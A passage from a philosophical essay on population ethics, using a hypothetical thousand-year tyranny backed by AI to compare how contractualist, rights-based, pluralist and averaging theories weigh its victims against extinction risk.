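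Kumar might reply that nobody can know in advance who the patients will be. Martin grants that this matters in the medical case, because there are real people who might turn out to need either treatment. But she thinks using up the resources is different, because nobody who could be born into the depleted world could also be born into the conserved one. Roberts takes nearly the opposite view. Just before the couple sign Kavka's contract, the chance that they will have this particular child is minute, and it is just as minute if they decide to have a child without the contract. Since the child would be better off free, the contract lowers its expected well-being. Similarly, the person born in the third century after the takeover had an equally tiny chance of being born in either world and would have fared much better in the free one. Adding up these tiny expected losses over everyone who might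 have been born gives the full 10^13 person-years.

Much depends on whether one asks what would have happened to this person without the takeover or what could have happened, given what anyone knew beforehand. Under the first question, the takeover is a condition of the person's existence, while under the second it is one of countless events that preceded an extremely unlikely birth. The second question seems more useful to someone deciding whether to resist a takeover, but less useful to a person already living under the regime who wants to know whether they would have been better off without it.

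### Counting the victims as future people

Longtermists can count the regime's later victims without any of these theories because, as Belfield pointed out, they treat a person's date of birth as morally irrelevant. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley rest their case for longtermism partly on the same principle in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. If one compares the well-being of the two populations, it doesn't matter whether they contain the same people.

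Greaves and MacAskill apply the point to rulers who use superintelligent AI to entrench themselves. Unlike extinction, such a takeover need not make the future population smaller, and rulers might want a great many followers. They argue that improving the lives of a large population of roughly fixed size is good on almost any plausible view of population ethics, so the case for preventing such a regime does not require thinking it good to create more people. They acknowledge that narrow views imply otherwise, and regard this as a reason to reject those views. This is a strong reply to a critic who cares about the person born in the regime's third century.

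But the reply also counts everyone who lives after the regime falls, which makes the victims' share small again. A wide person-affecting view can exclude people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, but it can't exclude these later people from a choice between a temporary tyranny and a permanent one, because later generations exist in either case.

Mogensen, as Southan summarises him, resists the longtermist's conclusion for a different reason. He grants that a happier far future would be better but denies that anyone has a duty to bring it about. In the example, Hiroko can have a mildly happy child, a different and gloriously happy child, or no child, and she would be equally content with each. It seems permissible for her to have no child instead of the gloriously happy one, and to have the mildly happy child instead of none. Mogensen concludes that she may also choose the mildly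 happy child over the gloriously happy one, since nobody is worse off for it. On his view, the prospect of a gloriously happy life can justify considerable sacrifice to create someone without making it a duty to do so.

His argument concerns raising the future's average well-being, and it would not cover people whose lives under the regime were worse than nothing. But if most people born under the regime had lives worth living, a similar argument might apply to them. Someone who could stop the takeover would then have a duty to the ten billion people already alive to do so, and a very good but optional reason to act for the sake of most of the 125 billion born later.

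## Rights, and whether many small claims can outweigh grave ones

Mogensen's argument limits what people owe to those who will be born later. Another objection applies even if everyone counts equally, whenever they are born. This objection is to adding the years of different people into a single total, as if one person were going to live through them all, which is how the share-of-potential measure makes the thousand-year tyranny a millionth of the future.

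A millionth of an eighty-year life is about 42 minutes. Someone who was wretched for 42 minutes of an otherwise good life could sensibly call it a small part of that life, because the same person enjoyed the rest. But no single person enjoys the rest of humanity's billion years. Someone born in the regime's third century lives their whole life under tyranny and sees none of the free centuries that follow.

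### Separate people

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. One person can reasonably undergo a painful operation for the sake of better health later, but utilitarians, he thought, extend this way of choosing to a whole society. Robert Nozick added in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that talk of sacrifice for the good of society is misleading, because no social entity suffers the loss and later enjoys the gain. There are only individual people, some of whom are used to benefit others. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons. The phrase "humanity's potential" invites the mistake they described, because it sounds like something that belongs to humanity in the way a promising future belongs to a child.

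A longtermist can accept all this and still add up harms across people. Most people think two deaths are worse than one, even though no one person suffers both. So the objection needs cases in which adding leads to the wrong conclusion, and the best-known one is Scanlon's. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, a post by the effective altruism research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses it to explain contractualism. Jones, a technician, is getting very painful shocks from exposed wires in a television transmitter room. The only way to help him is to turn off the equipment, which would interrupt the World Cup final worldwide for ten minutes. Scanlon holds that you should help Jones, however many people are watching.

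A contractualist explains this by considering the objections one at a time. Each viewer can object only that she would miss ten minutes of football, and Jones has a much stronger objection. The viewers cannot combine their objections into one large objection, because no single person would suffer the combined loss.

If humanity goes extinct or falls under a permanent tyranny, each future person loses much more than the ten minutes of football each viewer would miss. To use this case against longtermism, a critic has to show that each future person still has only a weak claim, as each viewer does.

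### Claims that are close enough in strength

Never adding claims together also gives strange results. If you could save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia, most people would think you should save the ten, though each of them has less to lose. A person's claim is stronger the more difference your help would make to their well-being. Limited aggregation is a compromise on which weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one, but only if each is close enough to it in strength to count as "relevant". On this view, quadriplegia is relevant to death and a headache is not, so no number of headaches can outweigh a life.

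According to Alex Voorhoeve, a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one if the person who holds it may put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim. For example, you may keep the use of your limbs rather than save a stranger's life, but you may not let a stranger die to spare yourself a headache.

Contractualists may be able to reach a similar view without adding claims together. Scanlon argues that you should save two people from death instead of one, because otherwise the second of the two could complain that you acted as if they were not there. Rethink Priorities extends the argument to a choice between saving Nora from death and saving others from paraplegia. If there is only one other person, you should save Nora. Each person added to the group can demand that their presence make some difference, and eventually you should save the group.

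On limited aggregation, the number of people living under a tyranny matters. A lifetime of harsh oppression is surely close enough to death in seriousness that the claims of ten billion subjects can be added together. Someone who holds this view can therefore say that the regime's hundred billion lives make it an enormous catastrophe, while denying that the far future must always take priority.

### Why efforts to help the far future yield weak claims

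In the philosopher Emma Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), a philanthropist called Arthur has to choose between two causes. He can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research in a country of a hundred million people, who each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. His donation would halve that risk. In expectation the research saves fifty lives, five times as many as the treatment.

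Curran uses Arthur's choice as a model for efforts to help the far future. Nobody can steer the distant future reliably, so such efforts improve each future person's prospects only slightly, and the case for them depends on how many people there will be. She sets the non-identity problem aside and assumes that future people have the same kind of claims as people alive today.

She first considers the claims ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome. Each person's claim then depends on how much their prospects would improve. Each patient goes from almost certain death to almost certain survival. Each citizen's risk of death falls by five in ten million, which for someone with forty years left to live is worth about ten minutes of life. Compared one by one, the patients' claims are far stronger than the citizens'.

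Under limited aggregation, Arthur may add up the citizens' claims only if they are relevant to the patients'. Curran turns Voorhoeve's idea into what she calls the Sacrifice Test. A claim to avoid a smaller harm is relevant to a claim to avoid a greater one only if someone would be allowed to refuse the smaller harm when accepting it would spare another person the greater. She imagines that Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Most people think it would be wrong for him not to cross. So a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a large one, and Arthur may not add up the hundred million citizens' claims against the patients'.

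One can instead judge claims ex post, by what people will be able to say once the outcome is known, whoever they turn out to be. An earlier version of the paper, Curran's *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (2022), illustrates the difference with five doses of a medicine. Bernard is dying and needs all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease, and one dose each would protect them all. Ex ante, Bernard has the strongest claim, since each of the others faces only a one-in-five risk. Ex post, one of the five will die without the medicine, and that person's claim is as strong as Bernard's.

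This seems to help the longtermist. If the risks to the hundred million citizens were independent, so that one person's death did not affect anyone else's chances, Arthur could expect about fifty more of them to die without the research, and he could tell the ten patients so.

An AI catastrophe is different because it would kill either everyone in the country or nobody, so there is no possible outcome in which fifty people die. Ex post, there are a hundred million claims not to die, but Arthur must discount each by 99.99995% because the research is so unlikely to make the difference, which leaves each claim as weak as it was ex ante. Arthur also cannot tell the patients that he let them die to save fifty others, since he is almost certain that treating them would have led to no other deaths. Curran concludes that adding up these claims would be disrespectful to the patients, and that Arthur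 must pay for the treatment on both the ex ante and ex post views.

### Freeing ten billion people or lowering the risk of extinction

Suppose the thousand-year regime has just taken power, and a group of people can either bring it down or lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred thousand. On the billion-year estimate, bringing the regime down saves 10^13 person-years, while lowering the extinction risk saves 10^14 in expectation. Someone who simply adds up expected value should leave the regime in place.

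Curran's argument reverses this. Each of the regime's subjects has a claim to forty years of free life. For a future person who would live to eighty, a chance of one in a hundred thousand is worth about seven hours. Each subject's claim is therefore fifty thousand times as strong. Considering the claims ex post makes no difference, because extinction is all or nothing. Even if the rescue had only a 1% chance of success, each subject's claim would be worth nearly five months, or five hundred times as much as the future person's.

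Even seven hours is generous, because the future people in this example would never exist if humanity went extinct. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists can accept that people have a claim to come into existence. But any particular future person has a tiny chance of being born whatever anyone does, so Rethink Priorities calls such a claim infinitesimally weak.

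The number of future people does not affect this comparison. Even if humanity settled the galaxies and the future held 10^34 person-years, each future person's claim would still be worth seven hours. The size of the future also does not matter on narrow person-affecting views, but only because those views exclude most future people, who count here as much as anyone else.

The result is less secure when people can reduce the risk by more. If the group could lower it by a whole percentage point, at the low end of what Belfield hopes good policy might achieve, each future person's claim would be worth nearly ten months. That is still much less than forty years, so a contractualist who compares claims one by one would still bring down the regime. Under limited aggregation, the answer depends on whether a 1% chance of death is relevant to a life under tyranny. It may well pass the Sacrifice Test,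 since many people would say that you may refuse to run that large a risk for a stranger. If it does, the claims of 10^17 future people add up in full, and on the expected totals they outweigh the regime's victims by ten thousand to one. Curran could reply that someone with a 1% chance of preventing extinction still doesn't expect to save anybody. But without that further condition, limited aggregation protects the victims only when the alternative has a tiny chance of success.

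### Refusing to add at all

Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, considers a stricter view, which she takes from John Taurek and Weyma Lübbe. Taurek imagined six people who need a medicine to survive. Five need a fifth of the supply each, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Each of the five is better off if they get the medicine, and David is better off if he does, but Taurek argued that there is nobody for whom it is better that five people survive instead of one. Lübbe would therefore give everyone an equal chance with a 50–50 lottery. Moreno adds that the strength of a claim still matters, so David should have priority if the others have only broken hands.

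Taurek's argument rules out judging the tyranny by its share of humanity's future, which makes it look small. But it also rules out judging the tyranny by its absolute harm, as some critics want to, because a hundred billion lives is also a sum. If one regime rules ten billion people and another rules ten thousand equally badly, the larger regime is not worse for anyone.

Moreno admits that it sounds implausible to deny that ten thousand fatal car accidents are worse than one. She replies that someone who refuses to add up people's claims can still save more people whenever this doesn't mean abandoning anyone else. People who don't yet know which group they will belong to can also agree to a policy of saving the most, since it gives each of them the best chance of being saved. Present and future people cannot make this agreement, because people alive today already know they would be on the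 losing side.

She first argues that if only the strongest claim matters, the far future seems to take priority, because so many people will live in it that the worst-off person of all time is probably among them. Her answer changes when she considers probability. She compares a ship that may sink with a thousand people on board and a disease that threatens a thousand people independently. In each case you can lower everyone's risk of death by one in a thousand, which saves one life in expectation. But the chance that you save anybody is only 0.1% for the ship, and over 60% for the disease. Extinction and the effects of a misaligned superintelligence resemble the ship.

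Moreno tentatively concludes that people who refuse to add up claims should focus on the near and medium term. More people will live in the next few centuries than are alive now, so some of the strongest claims are probably theirs, and we may still be able to help them with reasonable confidence. They would include people born in the regime's third century, who, setting the non-identity problem aside, have strong claims on anyone who can reliably bring the regime down soon after it takes power. She also accepts work against extinction where it has a good enough chance of success.

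### Trouble for limited aggregation

The rule that only claims of similar strength can be weighed against each other can rank a rescuer's options in a circle, so that whichever she chooses, she should have chosen another. Suppose she can save one person's life, a thousand people's hands or a million people's fingers. A hand seems relevant to a life, so she should save the hands rather than the life. A finger seems relevant to a hand, so she should save the fingers rather than the hands. But a finger is arguably not relevant to a life, so she should save the life rather than the fingers.

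In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (2020), the philosopher Joe Horton argues from risk that no theory of limited aggregation is adequate. Cases like this one show the difficulty. A million people each have a migraine, and a pill would cure it but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing whoever takes it. Each of them would reasonably take the pill, just as people accept the risk of driving to the chemist for a painkiller. But if it is certain that exactly one of the million would die, a health minister who gives everyone the pill accepts one death to cure a million migraines, which limited aggregation is supposed to rule out. Withholding the pill denies all of them something that each has good reason to want, but if she hands it out, she needs to explain why she would have to stop if she learned who would die.

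Risks spread over many people are also a problem for theories that compare claims one by one. In a discussion of *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, one commenter assumed that each antimalarial bednet has a 0.3% chance of preventing a death, so 330 million nets would almost certainly save at least 988,000 people. If claims are judged ex ante, by the risk each person faces beforehand, each recipient has a weaker claim than a single patient who is sure to die without treatment, so the patient comes first. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory, or at least its ex ante version.

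### Unlikely catastrophes and people alive now

Curran's reasoning also applies to people alive now, such as Arthur's hundred million citizens. She acknowledges this in her chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, where she describes a city of ten million people beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would make them safe, but the same money would save Donald, a patient in a distant city. The project would save five thousand lives in expectation, and most people think a government should pay for it. However, everyone in the city lives or dies together, so on Curran's account their claims are weak both ex ante and ex post, and Donald should get the money.

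The case matters for AI-backed rule because most action against it has to come before the takeover. Suppose a law would cut the chance of the thousand-year regime from 1% to 0.9%. For people alive at the time, the expected benefit equals that of sparing ten million of them the regime for certain. But each person's claim to the law amounts to about two weeks of free life, while a patient who will die without treatment has a claim to forty years. So the argument that gives people already living under a tyranny priority over the far future would, before the takeover, also give almost any dying patient priority over preventing the tyranny.

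One solution Curran suggests for the contractualist is to justify a whole programme of precautions together, since over many volcanoes, floods and earthquakes a government can be confident of saving somebody. This helps less if the programme has only a 70% chance of saving lives, because a claim discounted by 30% is still weaker than Donald's. Governments could also abuse this reasoning by attaching useless projects to a successful programme and claiming the same justification for them. A world takeover is hard to include in such a programme because it is a single event, not one of a long series.

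Her other suggestion seems more promising. Earthquake-resistant buildings reliably save lives when an earthquake comes, and the chance that they will be needed grows with time. Efforts to improve the far future have a low chance of success because nobody knows what would work, and waiting longer doesn't help. By this reasoning, the reliability of safeguards against an AI-backed takeover matters a good deal. If a safeguard would almost certainly stop anyone who tried, and someone is likely to try sooner or later, it resembles an earthquake-resistant building, and people alive now and in later centuries have strong claims to it ex post. Vague efforts to make takeovers a little less likely can't be defended this way.

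### Answers to Curran

In the 2025 paper, Curran responds to the objection that the risks longtermists worry about may be much larger than one in a million. She replies that future people's claims are weak because any one effort changes the risk so little, not because the risk itself is small. She makes an exception for cases like money left in trust, which can help future people with high probability. She also leaves open whether future people whom we expect to be badly off have stronger claims, as many theories of fairness would suggest. People facing a permanent tyranny might have such claims, since they would exist and live badly, but it is hard to see how people whom extinction would prevent from existing could have them.

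The other objection concerns the order of the steps. If Arthur decided which claims were relevant before discounting them for probability, the hundred million claims not to die would be as serious as the patients' and he could add them up. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path over an island where one person lives. The route would save many travellers time, but there is a tiny chance that a plane will fall on the islander. If relevance came first, the islander's claim not to die would make the travellers' claims irrelevant, and nobody could impose a tiny risk of death for an ordinary benefit.

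Longtermists can also challenge the whole approach by appealing to the stakes. Greaves and MacAskill argue that any plausible theory must explain why ordinary moral limits give way when millions of lives are in danger, and they think the explanation will lead back to longtermism. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, disagrees, and Moreno finds his answer convincing. One of the conflicts Heikkinen identifies arises when people must choose between meeting the strongest present claim and setting up a mechanism that will reliably bring smaller benefits to a great many people in the long run, so it doesn't depend on low probabilities.

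Curran thinks a plausible theory should not require anyone to let one person die to spare many others an inconvenience, and should at least permit work on catastrophic risks. Her arguments suggest that there may be no consistent theory that does both.

### Rights as limits

Claims to help are only part of morality. The regime's rulers fail to help their subjects, but they also imprison them, spy on them and take away their say in how they live. Nozick treated rights against such treatment as limits on what anyone may do. On his view, you may not murder an innocent person even if that is the only way to prevent five murders. Respecting rights in this sense does not mean trying to minimize violations, an aim Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights.

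If people have a right not to live under a tyranny, rulers may not impose one, and nobody may help them, even if it would take up only a millionth of the future. The size of that share doesn't affect whether the act is allowed. This directly answers the fear that longtermists would be willing to sacrifice the regime's victims.

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people who do not yet exist already have rights because they are likely enough to exist. If people today spend money on trivial benefits for themselves when they could have used it to limit climate change, he argues, they wrong the people of two thousand years from now at the moment they decide, even if a later generation solves the problem. On this account, the takeover would, on the day it happened, wrong the people expected to live in the regime's third century, even if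 rebels brought the regime down before those people were born.

Floris holds that future people's rights are less stringent than those of people alive now but can sometimes override them, and that this makes the long-term future a key moral priority, though not the overriding one. His conclusion is more favorable to longtermism than Curran's, but it doesn't answer her argument. She already gives future people's claims the same standing as anyone's, and finds them weak because present efforts make so little difference to any one person. Giving future people less stringent rights cannot make their claims stronger. His argument works best for harms like climate change, which present people can affect fairly reliably.

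Rights of this kind also give a rescuer little guidance. An asteroid that kills everyone violates nobody's rights, while a single wrongful imprisonment violates someone's, yet few people would conclude that the imprisonment is worse. If one regime murders its opponents and another only jails them, both acts are forbidden, but a rescuer who can bring down just one regime needs to know which is worse. People may also have a right to be rescued. But when two people have equally strong rights to rescue and only one can be saved, Floris would have the rescuer toss a coin, and that alone does not show what to do when the choice is between groups of different sizes.

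One could rank catastrophes by the number of people whose rights they violate. The regime violates the rights of about 135 billion people, counting those alive at the takeover and those born later. But on the billion-year estimate, about 10^17 people would live after it falls. A reform that spared one in 740,000 of them a comparable injustice would prevent as many violations as stopping the tyranny. Counting violations therefore has the same problem with large numbers as counting person-years. The ranking also has a grim implication, because an asteroid that painlessly killed everyone would prevent every later violation.

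### Domination under a mild ruler

Adding up well-being can easily miss the injury that Philip Pettit calls domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are dominated, and so unfree, when someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes every day, but only because the master allows it, and he has reason to keep the master in a good mood.

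Suppose the thousand-year regime is mild. Its rulers use AI systems to watch everyone and could stop any meeting or remove any person, but they rarely do, and they keep their subjects healthy and entertained. If life under the regime is nearly as good as free life, the loss is far less than a millionth of the future's value. But on Pettit's account, all ten billion people are unfree from the first day, and so is everyone born later, however comfortable they are.

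Rulers backed by AI could dominate their subjects more completely than crueller regimes did, because they would no longer need their subjects' cooperation. The rulers' kindness would be the subjects' only protection, and the subjects could do nothing if a successor were less kind.

The severity of this injury is harder to judge. Many people today are dominated to some degree by employers, relatives or officials, and most would not compare it to a catastrophe. Someone who thinks domination is a serious injury has to explain how much a comfortable but powerless person loses, and people who care mainly about well-being may answer that the loss is very small. Many people would still refuse to live under the mild regime given the choice, which suggests they value something besides comfort.

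Pettit treats freedom from domination as a goal for the state to promote, not as a fixed limit of the kind Nozick defends. If people pursue that goal across all of time, a 1% chance that the regime is permanent matters far more than the thousand years, just as it did when we added up person-years. Someone who treats domination as a limit avoids this sum and holds that nobody may take such power over other people, however mildly they would use it. But a rescuer still has to decide whether a mild regime over ten billion people matters more than a brutal one over ten million.

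## Pluralist views on what makes a catastrophe bad

A regime can take away people's power while the usual measures of well-being improve. 80,000 Hours imagines a scenario in which the executives of two AI companies gradually gain control of what Americans read and hear. By 2035 the economy has tripled, and people's news and AI advisers all suggest there is little to worry about. Someone who added up incomes might judge the country better off, though hardly anyone in it has a say in its future.

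Value pluralists hold that several distinct things matter and that no single quantity captures them all. They usually include justice, freedom and equality, along with the meaning of particular lives, which later lives cannot replace. The calculation that makes the thousand-year tyranny a millionth of the future counts only well-being, so pluralists can object that it leaves out much of what makes tyranny terrible. This objection does not refute the share-of-potential measure, because Greaves defines existential catastrophe by the expected value of the future, and a longtermist can include justice and freedom in that value. The tyranny's share then depends on how these values combine with well-being.

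### Adding freedom and justice to the total

Suppose all values can be measured on a common scale, so that an unjust year in prison is as bad as losing some number of happy years. If the loss of freedom and justice in a year of tyranny is nine times as bad as the loss of well-being, the total damage is ten times as great as when only well-being counts. The tyranny's share of the future then rises from one millionth to ten millionths. But if we also count the freedom and justice in free years, the value of the future grows tenfold too, and the share returns to one millionth.

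Longtermists can value freedom for its own sake, alongside happiness, without changing their priorities. If the value of freedom grows with the number of people who have it, a long future contains a vast amount of freedom as well as happiness, so the usual argument from large numbers, which Greaves and Tarsney set out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, still applies.

Some losses do not grow with population. If the regime wiped out a people's language, a larger future population would not bring it back or make the loss smaller. But a pluralist who gives that loss a fixed value must still compare it with everything else. If the loss were as bad as losing a trillion person-years, it would equal a ten-millionth of the future's value on the billion-year estimate, and far less if humanity settled other galaxies.

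### Temkin's asteroid machines

In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), the philosopher Larry Temkin questioned many common assumptions about ranking outcomes. In a later book about helping people in need, he discussed longtermism using an example with invented numbers. A donor can lift a hundred million people out of desperate poverty, giving each of them 75 good years instead of 15 miserable ones, which Temkin scores as 825 billion units of welfare. The donor can instead pay for a machine that has a one in a thousand chance of stopping an asteroid, when the chance of such an asteroid in the next 200 years is one in 250,000.

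The machine improves humanity's chance of surviving by only four billionths. But Temkin supposes that survival would very probably lead to 500 million years of excellent life for a hundred billion people at a time, so the machine is worth 36,000 billion units, over 43 times the 825 billion from ending the poverty. Then the donor receives more money and learns that the machine has a one in twenty chance of failing. A backup is worth 1,800 billion units. The backup has a 50% chance of failing, so a second backup is worth 900 billion. Both backups are therefore also worth more than ending the poverty.

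Temkin accepts the arithmetic and agrees that reducing existential risk deserves significant resources. But he thinks expected utility is a tool that cannot settle how much weight to give its results, and he would help the poor. The philosopher Nick Beckstead told him that nobody recommends projects like the asteroid machine, because work on AI, nuclear weapons or threats to democracy could do thousands or millions of times more good. Temkin replied that once people had funded all the better projects, the same reasoning would still put the asteroid machine ahead of the poor. His reply seems right in principle, though it matters less in practice while the better projects still need money.

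In the case of the thousand-year regime, Temkin's approach would let rescuers free ten billion people instead of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred thousand, even though the second option has ten times the expected total. His example does not show what they should do if they could lower the risk by one in a thousand. Someone who does not decide by the expected total needs another way to tell when reducing the risk should take priority.

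### Average welfare and the lives already over

A pluralist might also deny that a world's value is the sum of the values of the lives in it. Equality, for instance, is a relation between people, so how one person's life affects equality depends on how everyone else is doing. The simplest theory that rejects the sum is average utilitarianism, which holds that a world is as good as the average life in it.

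Let a free life be worth 1 and a life under the regime 0. If the ten billion people alive today live freely but have no children, the average life is worth 1. If humanity instead lasts a billion free years, about 10^17 people live and the average is still 1, so extinction does not lower it. A thousand-year tyranny over a hundred billion of those people lowers the average by a millionth. On this theory, which judges outcomes by the average value of a life, the tyranny is therefore worse than extinction. People who think longtermists neglect the tyranny's victims might welcome that result.

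Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that such calculations leave out the "background population", everyone whose life our choices do not affect. About a hundred billion humans have ever lived, and they conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. If animals with smaller brains and shorter lives count for less than humans, the total could shrink to the equivalent of about 10^13 people, still a thousand times the present human population. Many of these animals died young, so suppose that their lives were worth 0 on average. The table shows how far extinction (through people having no children) and the tyranny would each lower the average.

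| Background population | Loss from extinction | Loss from the tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.000001 |
| 10^13 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |
| 10^20 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |

Once the calculation includes the animals, the tyranny is again about a millionth as bad as extinction. This is because adding one life worth w to n lives with an average of z changes the average by (w − z)/(n + 1). When n is enormous, adding one life hardly changes the effect of adding the next, so the effects add up. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism agrees with a theory that adds up how far each life is above or below the background average.

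They also calculate how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction, using an example where the risk is 50% and future people would be twice as well off as people today. With no background population, giving up 1% of present welfare is justified only if it lowers the risk by at least half a percentage point. With a background population of 10^13, a reduction of one in 400,000 is enough, and with 10^20, one in two billion. In the 10^13 case, the importance of survival still depends on the number of past animals rather than future people, so the result agrees only partly with an additive theory. The agreement becomes close only when the background population is larger than the whole future population, for example if the universe contains many other civilisations.

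An obvious reply is that decisions should take account only of lives still to come. Tarsney and Thomas answer with an example in which two people act in turn, each trying to raise the average welfare of those lives. The first must create either a person with welfare 0, who will live now, or a person with welfare -1, who will live later. The second will then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the first chooses the life at 0, it will be over when the second decides, so the second will create the one person at 6. If the first chooses the life at -1, the second will create three people at 5 to offset it. The first prefers this outcome and so creates the life at -1, although both would rather have had the life at 0 followed by the three at 5. This counts against ignoring the past, though many people may find it easier to accept than the idea that ancient mice affect how much extinction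 matters.

Average utilitarianism has a worse problem when the background average is high. If past lives were worth 1 on average, adding a billion people with lives worth 0.9 would lower the average about nine times as much as adding a million people with lives worth -10. Average utilitarianism would then imply that a mild regime over the billion is worse than a torture state over the million.

Theories that count inequality as bad also move towards additive ones when the background is large. Tarsney and Thomas consider a theory that subtracts a penalty from total welfare. The penalty is the average welfare gap between two people, multiplied by the size of the population and by a weight. The weight has to be below one half, because otherwise making a well-off person better off could make the world worse. If a hundred billion of 10^17 people live under the regime and the rest are free, the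 average gap is two millionths of a free life's welfare. The penalty is then less than a hundred billion free lives, which is the tyranny's direct loss of welfare. So including inequality less than doubles the tyranny's share, however large the future is. Equality also favours a permanent regime over a temporary one, because under a permanent regime nobody except the rulers would ever be better off than the subjects.

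### Priority for the worst off

Prioritarians think a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. This gives extra weight to the regime's subjects if their lives are among the worst. But prioritarians still add up everyone's weighted welfare, and they give the same priority to badly off people in any century. As with lives worse than nothing, the free future could contain far more badly off people than the regime does. If one in a thousand later lives were as bad as the subjects' lives, preventing a thousandth of those bad lives would do as much good as preventing the tyranny.

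The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that what matters is that everyone has enough. If only shortfalls below that level count, good free years add nothing to the total, and the tyranny's share depends on how many people in the free future would fall short. If one in a million people in that future fell as far short as the regime's subjects, the tyranny would account for half of all the shortfall on the billion-year estimate, rather than one millionth. But someone who counted only shortfalls would have to regard extinction as an improvement, because it would prevent all the later ones.

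Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber rank everyone from worst off to best off and give each person's welfare slightly less weight than that of the person before. Tarsney and Thomas show that this theory does not converge to any ordinary additive theory as the background grows. The weights add up to a finite total, so there is a limit to how much a larger future can matter. But if each person's weight were a millionth smaller than the previous person's, and a billion people in history had worse lives than someone living under the regime, that person's weight would be practically zero.

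The theory has other implications that Tarsney and Thomas call crazy. If enough people already have lives worth 100, it implies that adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000. In some cases, it also implies that adding one excellent life, only slightly worse than the best existing lives, makes things so much worse that no number of even better lives could make up for it.

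A stricter view gives absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering. Suppose the regime tortured one in twenty of its subjects, or five billion people. If even one life in a million after its fall included torture, the later victims would outnumber the regime's by twenty to one, so the regime's victims would still be outweighed, now by later torture instead of lost happiness. Absolute priority is also hard to accept when outcomes are uncertain, because it would put a one-in-a-billion chance of sparing one person torture ahead of freeing ten billion people from ordinary oppression.

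### Values without a common scale

Freedom and happiness may have no exchange rate. Yeoh (2025), in *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, draws on Temkin and the philosopher Ruth Chang to question whether longtermists can put all possible futures on a single scale. Chang thinks two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. A mild surveillance state ruling ten billion people and a brutal regime ruling a million might be on a par. If they were exactly equally bad, adding a thousand subjects to the surveillance state would make it the worse of the two, but many people would doubt that such a small change could decide the comparison.

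If injustice and lost welfare can be compared only roughly, reducing extinction risk doesn't always take priority over helping a regime's subjects. Suppose someone is sure only that the injustice of the tyranny is between 0 and 99 times as bad as the lost welfare. Bringing the regime down is then worth between 10^13 and 10^15 person-years, and lowering extinction risk by one in a hundred thousand is worth 10^14. Neither is better, so rescuers may reasonably choose either. But if humanity might settle other galaxies and the future held 10^34 person-years, the same reduction in risk would be worth 10^29, which is better even if the injustice is 99 times as bad as the lost welfare.

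Tarsney and Thomas suggest treating an incomplete theory as a set of complete ones, with one outcome better than another only if it is better on all of them. Their results then apply to each complete theory separately. They think gaps in comparability complicate the argument from large numbers but do not necessarily block it. A pluralist could block it by denying that there is any exchange rate between injustice and welfare. But then curing a disease that afflicts a billion people would be no better than preventing one wrongful night in jail.

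Temkin raises a deeper problem than vagueness. Kraut, reviewing *Rethinking the Good*, says the book's main theme is how people trade off the quality of harms against their quantity. Temkin uses what he calls spectrum arguments, in which a series of small, plausible steps leads to a conclusion almost nobody accepts.

A sequence of regimes could start with the harsh thousand-year tyranny. Each later regime lasts twice as long as the one before, but each year in it is a fifth less bad. Most people would probably think the second regime worse than the first, since it oppresses twice as many people almost as severely. After twenty steps, the regime lasts about a billion years, and a year in it is only about 1% as bad as a year in the first. Adding up the badness of every year makes it about 12,000 times worse than the first. Someone who thinks that no number of petty restrictions adds up to a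 thousand years of terror has to deny that one of the steps makes things worse or give up transitivity, the principle that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

Temkin argues that the trouble arises partly because some ideals are "essentially comparative", meaning that how good an outcome is depends on what it is compared with. On the narrow person-affecting view, for example, whether the takeover is bad for someone born in the regime's third century depends on whether that same person exists in the alternative. If Temkin is right, an outcome may have no fixed value to express as a share of the value of humanity's future. But without transitivity, people choosing which of several regimes to oppose may find that for each choice there is a better one. Temkin describes the way forward as "murky, at best".

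### Limits on how much each value can count

Temkin also sketched a model in which each ideal can raise or lower the value of an outcome only up to a limit. Suppose welfare can add at most 100 points and reaches that limit after 10^16 good person-years, or a population of ten billion over a million years. Suppose oppression can subtract at most 100 points and reaches that limit after 10^12 person-years, or the same population over a century.

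| Outcome | Welfare | Oppression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free future | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousand-year tyranny, then freedom | 100 | -100 | 0 |
| Permanent tyranny | 0 | -100 | -100 |

On this theory, the thousand-year tyranny is as bad as extinction, however large the future is. Lowering extinction risk by one in a hundred thousand is worth at most a thousandth of a point, while preventing the takeover is worth a hundred points. Of the theories in this section that rank outcomes by a number, this one comes closest to what the critics want.

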